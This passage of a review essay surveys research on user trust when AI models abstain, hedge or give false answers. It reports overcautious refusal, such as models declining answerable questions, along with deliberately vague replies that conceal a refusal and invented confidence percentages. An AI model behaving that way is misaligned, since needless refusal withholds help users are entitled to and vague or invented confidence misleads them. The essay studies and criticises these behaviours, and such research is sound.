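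This result is disappointing, but the experiment wasn't a fair test of whether candor makes people trust an assistant more. Half of the answers were false in every group, whether or not the assistant abstained. The abstaining assistant didn't have a stricter standard for answering, so participants had no good reason to trust its other answers more.

The choice of questions also made the inference harder to draw. The researchers took them from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and skipped any on obscure topics. So the assistant said it couldn't answer questions such as what happens if you swallow gum or whether you should wash chicken before cooking it. Skipper's rule about humility makes an exception for ignorance of easy things, which seems to apply here. A better test would have the assistant abstain on obviously hard questions and be right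 more often on the rest. It would also control the order of the replies, because Nahar's random order made it impossible to see whether an abstention changed how people rated the next answer.

### People who want a definite answer

Psychologists call a person's preference for definite knowledge over ambiguity the need for cognitive closure. People who score high on it tend to settle on a conclusion quickly and stick to it. Nahar and colleagues measured it before the session by asking participants to rate how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain".

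Satisfaction was 1.96 points lower with an abstention than with an answer among people with a low need for closure, and 1.93 points lower among people with a high one. The researchers had expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with abstentions, which leave a question open. Disliking an unanswered question seems to be nearly universal, or at least unrelated to this trait.

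Need for closure did affect people's opinion of the assistant as a whole. Among people one standard deviation above average in need for closure, the assistant that always answered scored 3.64, while the abstaining assistants averaged 3.23. Among people one standard deviation below average, the abstaining assistants scored higher, at 3.30 compared with 3.06, though that difference could be due to chance. So although abstaining had almost no effect on average, it lowered the assistant's standing among people with a high need for closure and may have raised it among people with a low need.

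People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. A company that tuned its assistant to please the users who most dislike abstention would give fabrications to the people least likely to notice them. Nahar and colleagues therefore recommend changing how an assistant communicates its uncertainty to these users, instead of lowering its standard for answering.

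Participants were much less hostile to abstention when asked about it in general than their ratings of individual replies would suggest. They had just rated fabrications well above abstentions, yet they gave the statement "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all" an average score of 3.03, about the middle of the scale. People's considered view of what an assistant should do may differ from their reaction when it does that to them.

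### Reasons, wording and alternatives

In Nahar's experiment, only giving a reason made an abstention noticeably more acceptable. With two abstentions, a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which isn't a reliable difference. Which of the two reasons the assistant gave made no difference.

How often the assistant abstained mattered only when it gave reasons. Without reasons, participants disliked two abstentions about as much as four, probably because their satisfaction could hardly fall any further. Reasons helped when there were two abstentions but not when there were four, and it isn't clear why. Participants who saw four abstentions saw each stock reason twice, and a repeated phrase can start to sound like an excuse. The researchers also tested whether giving a reason makes the assistant seem more confident, and found no reliable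 evidence that it does.

After the session, participants who had seen explained abstentions also viewed AI refusals in general less negatively than participants who had seen unexplained ones. They were less inclined to call refusals frustrating or a sign of failure (2.97 against 3.30, where higher is more negative), but their opinion of the assistant itself was no better.

Other studies have varied the wording more widely, but many of them concern refusals on policy grounds, which users treat differently from admissions of ignorance. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from what he calls technical ones, where the model lacks the capability, context or information to answer.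 Ordinary replies won 36% of comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. (Voters can declare a tie, so ordinary replies win less than half the time.) Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can come across as a judgement of the person asking, while a technical one looks like a limitation of the model. A study that combines the two kinds would exaggerate how much users dislike admissions of ignorance.

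Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran one study on denials based on technical limitations and another on denials based on policy restrictions. In both, they compared a brief denial without justification with three more elaborate styles, which they called factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, in which the model turns the conversation to something related that it can help with.

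Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied only policy refusals. Their 480 participants each imagined having a particular motive for eight requests. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book or to use against a group of people. The model then refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered something related instead, complied partially, or complied in full. Participants reacted worst to flat refusals, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. They reacted better to explanations and redirection. Short of full compliance, partial compliance did best, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. Participants preferred full compliance overall, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions.

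Partial compliance has worked well for refusals, but an assistant that doesn't know the answer shouldn't use it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and that never states that the model is refusing. This may be a tactful way to withhold something dangerous. But if a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and an assistant that doesn't know replies with pleasant generalities about the medicine, the parent may be more satisfied than she would be with "I don't know". She still hasn't learned the most important thing, that she needs to ask somebody else.

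An honest version would first say what the assistant doesn't know, then add what it does know or where the answer can probably be found. This is close to the diverting style that Wester's participants liked, and it fits Pasch's finding that voters were kinder to refusals that were detailed and engaged with the particular request. It is hard to guess how much of the gap between an abstention and a fabrication this would close. Giving only a reason closed about 40% of it in Nahar's experiment when abstentions were rare, and a reason is less useful to a user than a pointer to the answer.

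### Abstaining on questions the model could have answered

Sometimes a model declines a question it could have answered correctly, and users are right to be annoyed. Their dissatisfaction has so far looked like a result of the model's honesty, but these abstentions aren't honest reports of ignorance.

Such needless abstentions can be very common. Nahar and colleagues cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of fabrication among the answers it attempted in a factual task, partly because it declined to answer 57% of the questions it should have answered. Such a model scores very well on a measure that counts only false answers.

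A model may also abstain for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test of three models on true-or-false questions, with and without "Unknown" as an extra option. Without it, the models were right between 62% and 88% of the time. With it, they abstained on about a third of the questions and their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on average, so they were abstaining on many questions they had previously got right. Replacing "Unknown" with a random, unrelated word had a similar effect, so the models were evidently responding, at least in part, to the presence of an extra option rather than its meaning. Adding the option made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

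Models also make the opposite error. According to Nahar and colleagues, *AbstentionBench* (2025) shows that even leading models struggle to abstain when they should. It includes questions that have no known answer or are beyond a model's knowledge, and counts a reply as an abstention if the reply admits ignorance, expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. So users can't be sure that an assistant has the answer when it gives one, or lacks it when it abstains.

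There is less evidence on how users react to needless abstentions. Papenmeier and colleagues had their software abstain only on phrases that really were ambiguous, and left abstention on clear ones to future research. Nahar's experiment comes closest to testing this, although the paper doesn't present it that way. Any current chatbot can answer questions like whether brown sugar is healthier than white, so nearly all of the abstentions in the experiment were needless. Participants intensely disliked them but didn't rate the assistant lower overall.

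This doesn't show that needless abstentions are harmless, because the participants hadn't chosen the questions and didn't need the answers. They also had no other assistant to ask, and asking another is the easiest way to find out that an abstention was needless. Chatbot Arena shows two replies side by side, so its users often see one model answer a question that the other says it can't. Technical refusals there won only 13% of the time against ordinary replies.

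### From disliking an abstention to trusting less

Users dislike it when an assistant declines to answer, and the evidence for this is about as strong as evidence in this field gets. But it doesn't show that declining reduces trust, because a rating of a single reply mostly reflects whether the user got what they came for. A customer may be annoyed that a pharmacy has run out of something without thinking any less of the pharmacist. A company that tracks satisfaction scores could easily mistake this kind of annoyance for lost trust.

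The votes in Chatbot Arena have a similar limitation. Many of the replies that beat a technical refusal were presumably correct, and a correct answer is better than an abstention. These votes are therefore weak evidence of how voters would compare an abstention with a fabrication, and even weaker evidence of which model they would believe next time.

A more direct test of trust is whether people act on the advice of an assistant that sometimes withholds it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, participants made a series of personal finance decisions without learning afterwards whether they or the assistant had been right. The researchers applied abstention at random and kept the quality of the advice the same for both groups, so the abstaining assistant's advice was no better than the other's. But participants who used it knew that it advised selectively.

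People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the assistant's advice if it sometimes abstained. Those who didn't tended to accept less, though this effect was weaker. An average over everyone would have obscured both effects.

The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort. People who think they know a subject have to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion, which gets tiring. In this experiment, they accepted less of the constant advice as the session went on, even though it was always sound. Abstentions gave them a rest and slowed the decline. People who feel out of their depth get no such rest, because they have to make the decision alone and may also wonder why the assistant abstained.

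If this explanation is right, the self-described experts' greater acceptance isn't quite a gain in trust either. They may have had more patience with the assistant without thinking it any more honest or skilled. But the result does contradict the idea that every abstention reduces the user's goodwill. It also suggests that abstentions are most likely to do so among people who depend on the assistant because they can't work out the answer themselves. These people would also have the most trouble recognizing a fabrication.

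Abstentions can also change people's decisions in ways that have little to do with trust. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients, based on real cases, who were in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them. An AI model estimated how likely each cause was. For some clinicians it showed every estimate, including the wrong ones. For others it replaced the wrong ones with a message that "the model defers to you". (To imitate a realistic system, the researchers also had it withhold a few correct estimates, which made up about 11% of those withheld.)

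On decisions where the model was liable to mislead, clinicians working without AI chose correctly 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong estimates reduced this to 50%. Withholding the estimates recovered only part of the loss, so abstaining was better than being wrong, as it had been with the laptops and jackets. But clinicians still failed to give a needed treatment more often than when they worked alone, especially those who had never used AI in their practice.

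Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm they understood that when the model deferred, it might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. Some still seem to have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. In acute respiratory failure this may be the more dangerous mistake, because leaving out a needed treatment can do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

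## How users react to answers given with expressed doubt

A hedged answer gives the user something to work with and warns her that it may be wrong. If she takes the warning seriously, the answer should frustrate her less than an abstention and mislead her less than a fabrication. If the answer later proves false, the warning may also help the assistant keep some of her trust. Until then, the assistant only sounds unsure, and how much trust it loses as a result seems to depend on what she thinks the doubt is about.

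### "I'm not sure" and "it's unclear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment on doubt expressed in ordinary language. Its 404 US participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most people wouldn't know the answers or find them with a single web search. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional search assistant, which were taken from Microsoft's Copilot and were right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw no expressions of doubt. For the other two, half of the replies began with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the web, and the groups with an assistant could also follow its links.

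| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the assistant's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the assistant's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Trusting beliefs (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Intention to use the assistant (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

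Doubt expressed in the first person reliably lowered agreement, confidence and the intention to use the assistant, compared with expressing no doubt. It also raised people's own accuracy by nine points. Doubt expressed impersonally had smaller effects, which could all be due to chance.

People who had read "I'm not sure" in half of the replies thought the assistant about as competent and honest as everyone else did, but they were less keen to use it. One of them called it "very non-committal". AVA's users also had mixed feelings about an assistant that admits ignorance. A company that measured only users' beliefs about competence and honesty, or only their intentions to use the assistant, would misjudge how they react to doubt.

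Accuracy improved because fewer people copied the assistant's mistakes. On the four questions the assistant got wrong, people with no assistant were right 65% of the time, while people who saw its replies without a hedge were right only 33% of the time. A first-person hedge raised this to 52% and an impersonal one to 48%, both still below the accuracy of people with no assistant. Hedges on correct replies lowered accuracy, from 92% to 89% in the first-person group and from 95% to 83% in the impersonal group.

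The two wordings may work differently. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 85% of the plain replies and 71% of the hedged ones. The drop in the first-person group was smaller, from 80% to 73%, and could be due to chance. But when a reply was wrong and carried no hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, against 33% in the impersonal group. "It's unclear" seems to have made people doubt the particular answer, while "I'm not sure" seems to have made them a little warier of the whole assistant. Kim and colleagues didn't test this directly, and the margins of error are wide.

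Participants' explanations fit that reading, though. Asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited the assistant's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. A few participants suspected other motives, such as wanting to seem human, avoiding liability, or following a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who thinks the assistant hedged for legal reasons has little reason to see the hedge as candor, or to check that answer more carefully than others.

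### Whether the wording matches what the model knows

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A real assistant could hedge when it is more likely to be wrong, because a language model's internal probabilities contain useful information about whether it is right, though the text it generates often doesn't convey this information.

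In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence fails to reach users. They recorded the probability that each of three models gave to its own answers to exam and trivia questions. Participants then read the model's explanation of each answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Both were scored on how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, and the participants scored about 60%. Participants also thought the models were right more often than they were, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers no better than the rest.

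In a second experiment, the researchers had the models state that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. The shortest replies gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about nine words. Others added a sentence or so of reasons, and the longest ran to around a hundred words. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, as it should, but it also rose with each step up in length, even though the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (they scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with none). A fabrication with a long explanation will therefore probably be more convincing than a bare one, even if the reasoning is worthless.

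Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant with honest wording by keeping only the judgements where the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence. On these, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout. The real benefit could be larger, since people who used one for a while might learn that its hedges are informative.

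Better judgement of the model didn't lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose correctly no more often when the wording matched the model's confidence. They had only their own knowledge to rely on, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Expressed doubt seems to help mainly when people can consult another source. Kim's participants could search the web, and their accuracy did improve.

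How strongly people react also varies a great deal between experiments. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Kim's participants ended up agreeing with more than 70% of the hedged replies, partly because people can agree with an answer without relying on it. People with no assistant gave the same answer as Copilot 58% of the time. Kim's replies also followed the hedge with supporting information and links. If length alone raises confidence, a few words of doubt at the start of a long and fluent reply may have little effect by the end.

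### Disclaimers that appear with every answer

Chatbots often carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether such a warning affects trust. They asked 508 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same chat, in which a chatbot called ChatAI gave a user correct information on the subject. Half first saw a disclaimer that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

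The disclaimer had no reliable effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation, and the difference in trustworthiness was around half that. People's existing attitude to chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

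Many participants may not have read the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the chatbot's data sources, but leaving these people out didn't change the results. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the warning may have been too generic, and that flagging particular claims might work better.

A standing disclaimer accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so a user can't learn from it whether a particular answer is wrong. At most it can lower her trust in all answers equally, and it may not do even that if she already knows that chatbots make mistakes. Doubt about a particular answer is more informative, provided that the assistant expresses it more often when it is wrong. The user can then check the doubtful answers and skip checking the others.

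Kim's hedges were placed at random, so they were no better than a disclaimer at indicating which replies were wrong. Participants could not know this, so they treated each hedge as a comment on the reply in front of them. They still benefited, because half of the replies were wrong and almost any prompt to check was useful. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to waste time or reject correct answers, and people would presumably start ignoring hedges too eventually.

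### Concealing the doubtful parts

A system that can tell which parts of an answer are doubtful can either show them to the user or hide them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared the two approaches. The 148 participants, who all worked at the researchers' company, imagined they were journalists and read four short biographies written by ChatGPT about people they had never heard of. On average, 43% of the claims in these biographies were false.

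Each participant saw one of five versions of the text. The first was the original. The second highlighted the false claims in orange, and the third highlighted the true ones in blue. The fourth, which the researchers call opaque, replaced each false claim with "[..]". The fifth made the false claims vague enough to be true, for example by changing "before moving to Paris in 1950" to "before moving to another country in the 1950s".

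| Version | Trusting beliefs (1–5) | Rated correctness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% |
| False claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% |
| True claims highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% |
| False claims removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% |
| False claims made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% |

Removing the false claims or making them vague raised trusting beliefs by about 0.6 points over the other versions. Participants didn't find these texts reliably less complete or less coherent, perhaps because they knew too little about the people to notice anything missing. Any differences in how eager they were to use the system could be due to chance.

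The last column comes from a test after each biography, in which participants used the text and a link to Wikipedia to judge whether one of the original claims was true or false. The test favored the two concealing versions because their readers had never seen the false claims they were judging.

Participants who saw orange highlighting got 66% of their judgements right, the lowest score of any group. The orange marked exactly the claims that were false, so anyone who took it at face value should have got nearly every judgement right. Many of these participants must have misunderstood the highlighting or not believed it. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), an earlier study by Do and others, found that all six of its ways of displaying factuality scores raised trust over a plain reply. Its participants rated the plain reply first,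 so they could compare. Those who had thought the plain reply inaccurate trusted the model more once they saw the scores, and those who had thought it accurate trusted the model less, though extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate something again.

Whether concealment deserves the trust it gains depends on what people are trusting. Readers who rated the edited texts as more correct were right, because human annotators had checked every claim against Wikipedia and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand.

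It is less clear that the model deserved the extra trust, since 43% of its claims had been wrong and people had caught the errors. An automatic detector would miss some false claims, leaving them in a text that otherwise looked careful, and would remove some true ones. Do and Geyer acknowledge that detectors make mistakes, and say their findings don't apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions where people need to check the output.

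The two methods of concealment also differ in candor. The mark "[..]" is a small abstention within an answer, because it shows readers that something is missing, while "another country in the 1950s" gives no sign that the model first came up with Paris in 1950. The vaguer wording isn't deceptive, though, if it reflects what the assistant has good grounds to believe. People say "sometime in the fifties" for the same reason. In Zheng's vague refusals, by contrast, the model withheld something it could have said. Leaving out an exact year is fine in a biography, but an omission matters when the user needs the missing detail, such as the number when a parent asks about a dose.

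### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An answer like "I'm not sure, but I think it was 2001" makes the speaker sound unconfident and presents the claim as uncertain. Most hedges do both, so when people dislike a hedge, it isn't obvious which of the two they dislike.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of them, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games using advice, each piece from a different adviser. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets. The researchers varied how confident the adviser sounded and, independently, how certain the advice was. The wordings in the table are shortened from examples in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), and the fourth combines two of them.

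| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | The Cubs will win. | There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win. |
| Unconfident adviser | I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win. | I am not sure, but I think there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win. |

Participants rated advisers who said "I am not sure" clearly lower, but they did not rate advice lower for being uncertain, and they followed it just as often. The wording of the uncertainty mattered somewhat, according to results quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post. People rated "a 57% chance" and "about a 57% chance" higher than a flat prediction, and rated "I am 57% confident" the same as a flat prediction. Ranges, such as a total score between 197 and 217 points, did not lower ratings, and neither did "more likely to win". But "will probably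 win" did, even though it means nearly the same thing as "more likely to win".

More than 80% of participants chose an adviser who gave an approximate chance over one who gave a flat prediction. This preference was stronger when the stated probability was higher, so an adviser gains less by reporting a chance close to 50%. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally at least as likely to follow a numerical forecast when it came with a confidence interval as when it did not.

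These results help to explain Kim's finding that "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's intention to use the assistant, while "it's unclear, but" didn't. The first phrase describes the adviser as unconfident, and the second describes the matter itself as uncertain.

To lose less trust when expressing doubt, an assistant should therefore attach the doubt to the claim. Asked when Adam Kalai finished his dissertation, it could reply that there is about a 70% chance it was 2001, or that it was between 2000 and 2003. Either answer should reduce trust less than "I'm not sure, but I think it was 2001". Microsoft's design guidance, which draws on Kim's experiment, lists both "I am 60% confident that" and "I'm not sure, but it seems" as examples of first-person doubt. The first is the better choice if people react to assistants as they do to sports advisers.

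That may be too optimistic for factual questions. People know that a baseball game can go either way, so an adviser who puts the chance at 57% sounds well informed, and one who is certain sounds rash. But the year of a dissertation is a matter of record, so a user who reads "70%" may conclude that the assistant doesn't know and that a better one would know.

The wordings that lose the least trust are also easy to misuse. "It's unclear when he finished" is false if the date is in a library catalogue and the assistant just doesn't know it. The phrase shifts the blame from the assistant to the evidence, which may be why users lose so little trust when they read it. A percentage sounds expert even when it has no basis, and a model that makes up its percentages is fabricating in a new way.

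The hedge that users mind least is not necessarily the one that protects them best. In Kim's experiment, the first-person wording put people off the assistant, but it was also the only wording that reliably made people's own answers more accurate. A company that tested hedges only for how little users mind them might well choose ones that users ignore.

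## How trust changes when an answer is shown to be false

A fabricated answer does little harm to users' trust in an assistant until they learn that it is false. *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment that measured the loss of trust at that point among 5,151 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly.

### One answer, before and after the truth

Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering somebody's question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer. Others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start on 500 mg of labetalol twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most were also shown that the chatbot's confidence was high or low, through a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer.

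Participants studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated how much they would trust the chatbot's responses on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the correct answer, were told whether the chatbot had been right, and rated their trust again.

Before people learned whether an answer was right, they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. The gap was 0.08 standard deviations, which means that a random person who had seen a right answer would be more trusting than a random person who had seen a wrong one about 52% of the time. After they learned the truth, the gap was 1.9 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 91%.

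About 4,100 of the participants had seen a confidence signal. Among them, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. Their overall impression of the chatbot rose by 0.43 points after a right answer and fell by 1.85 after a wrong one.

The fall was three times the size of the rise, but this could have happened without any bias toward bad news. Someone who already thinks an answer is probably right learns more from hearing that it's wrong than from having it confirmed. For a person who gave the answer a 76% chance of being right, a gain of 0.45 and a loss of 1.42 would balance out on average, as they should for someone unbiased. Participants initially rated the answers' accuracy at about 3.7 out of 5, which suggests that they expected the answers to be mostly right, although a rating isn't a probability.

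The subject of the question made no reliable difference to how much trust changed. Participants trusted the medical answers less from the start, but their trust in the chatbot fell about as much after it recommended a dangerous dose as after it gave bad advice on a houseplant. Perhaps this is because none of them was going to take the drug.

### A confident error against a doubtful one

A wrong answer lowered trust only slightly less when the chatbot had signalled low confidence than when it had signalled high confidence. The reported test statistics imply a gap of around 0.2 points. By the researchers' measure of effect size, whether the answer was right accounted for about 46% of the variation in how far trust moved, while the extra penalty for confident errors accounted for about 0.1%.

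Participants had at first thought the high-confidence answers slightly more accurate (3.77 against 3.62), so the confident chatbot probably had a little more trust to lose. That may partly explain the small penalty.

Yet the people interviewed for the same paper had expected a confident error to put them off the system altogether. People may be bad at predicting their own reactions, or a small label in a screenshot may be too weak a signal to provoke those reactions. Many participants can't have taken the low-confidence signals very seriously, because the signals lowered perceived accuracy by only 0.15 points. A warning that users heeded might better protect their trust in an assistant.

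The experiment has other limits. Participants hadn't asked the question and didn't need the answer. All they knew about the chatbot was one exchange, so a wrong answer was its entire record. When the researchers asked for the second rating, they reminded participants that the response was wrong, which may have encouraged some to lower their rating. Participants had no decision to make, so the ratings don't show whether they would have stopped relying on the chatbot. No version of the chatbot said "I don't know", so the experiment can't show how much trust it would have kept by doing so.

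### What users say about their own trust

People who have used an assistant for months report much milder reactions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT and similar assistants. Of the 187 who used them, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

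Many respondents had never trusted the assistant completely. Some said they were skeptical from the beginning, and one pointed out that people make mistakes too. About one in nine said their trust depended on what was at stake. One of them trusted the information fully when an error wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when it had to be right. Someone with this attitude already expects some fabrication, so finding one gives them little reason to trust the assistant less.

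The people who reported a significant loss had often expected more. One had believed "almost naively" that the assistant would probably answer everything correctly, and had become more critical over time. Others hadn't known that assistants fabricate until the survey showed them an example. One of them wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now felt insecure. Another had used the assistant to summarize a lot of texts and was wondering whether to stop using it altogether. So an exposed fabrication can also make users doubt earlier answers they accepted without checking.

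People who lost trust didn't always change what they did. Some went back to ordinary web searches, but one who had become suspicious didn't use ChatGPT any less.

The 49% figure probably makes users look more forgiving than they are. Only 68% of these users said they had personally come across a hallucination, so some of those whose trust was unchanged had nothing to react to. People who had given up on assistants after a bad experience were also less likely to answer a survey about using them. And respondents may not remember accurately how much they trusted assistants a year ago.

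Still, the survey and the screenshot experiment are compatible. A single error is the only evidence people have about an unfamiliar chatbot, but it is a small part of the evidence once a chatbot has answered hundreds of questions.

### Confident errors in a long series

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used bets to track people's trust in an AI over 60 questions. For each question, participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They then learned whether they were right. The AI was simulated, and the questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

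The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw 60 such questions. A second group saw ten, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones.

The first group bet 7 cents on average and correctly judged the AI's answers 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the second group. The second group's bets stayed low even though the AI had gone back to normal.

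The first group also saw many errors, since an AI that is right 70% of the time gets about 18 questions out of 60 wrong. Yet these participants quickly learned to bet more than they had at the start. Their AI had sounded doubtful when it was wrong, so they could anticipate most of the errors. The second group saw only three or four more errors, which alone seems unlikely to explain such a lasting drop. The second group's AI lost trust mainly because it had been wrong while claiming to be sure. Adults judged badly calibrated witnesses harshly for the same reason.

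Stated confidence therefore mattered far more in the betting game than in the screenshots. One likely reason is that the bettors had ten questions in which to learn that the assistant's confidence predicted its accuracy, which a user can't learn from one exchange. The bettors also had money at stake.

A third group saw five right answers given with only 10–40% confidence in place of the confident errors. Its bets also fell, but by less. Even so, the two kinds of mistake reduced earnings by almost the same amount. Participants later earned 4.0 cents per question if the AI had been confidently wrong and 4.2 if it had been needlessly doubtful, compared with 5.2 in the first group. So an assistant that expresses doubt about things it knows also becomes less useful, even if people resent it less.

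### How many errors it takes, and how slowly trust returns

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Answers judged correctly up to question 40 | Answers judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
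| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be due to chance. Three or more errors clearly lowered bets, but bets stopped falling after five. One exposed fabrication in an otherwise normal series may therefore reduce trust in an assistant only a little, while a run of them reduces it a lot.

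Bets hardly recovered. The difference in bets between each group that saw confident errors and the group that saw none was at least as large after question 40 as before it. People who had seen five or more errors did get better again at judging when the AI was right. They seem to have relearned how to interpret its confidence but remained less willing to bet on it.

A bet shows how sure participants were that they could tell good answers from bad ones with the AI's help. It isn't quite a measure of trust in the AI's answers, because participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. Measuring this is arguably more useful than measuring whether they liked the AI, but it means the results apply most directly to assistants that state their confidence.

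Other research finds that trust falls faster than it returns. According to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust generally grew as they watched a system perform accurately, but dropped right after trusting it had made one of their own predictions worse. Their next prediction was also worse, because they relied less on a system that was still more accurate than they were on average. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct themselves, cites earlier findings that regained trust often settles slightly below its original level.

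Trust in today's assistants also starts high, so it has more room to fall than to rise. Participants in a study by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on an AI assistant from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to be wary until it proved itself. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong became less persuasive. It won them over in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

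Even so, it persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation, when about 40% would have switched by chance. The researchers had chosen a question each participant was very unsure about. Consistently wrong assistants did much worse in a later experiment, where the last question was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. People who have caught an assistant in several errors can therefore resist it on questions they know something about, but many still follow it on unfamiliar ones, where a fabrication is hardest to notice.

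### Whether people desert machines that err

Researchers who study trust in AI often repeat the claim that people abandon a machine after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the source of this claim. It reported five studies that used simple statistical models, years before modern chatbots.

In the first study, participants used application data to predict how well real business students had done in their course. Some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or on their own.

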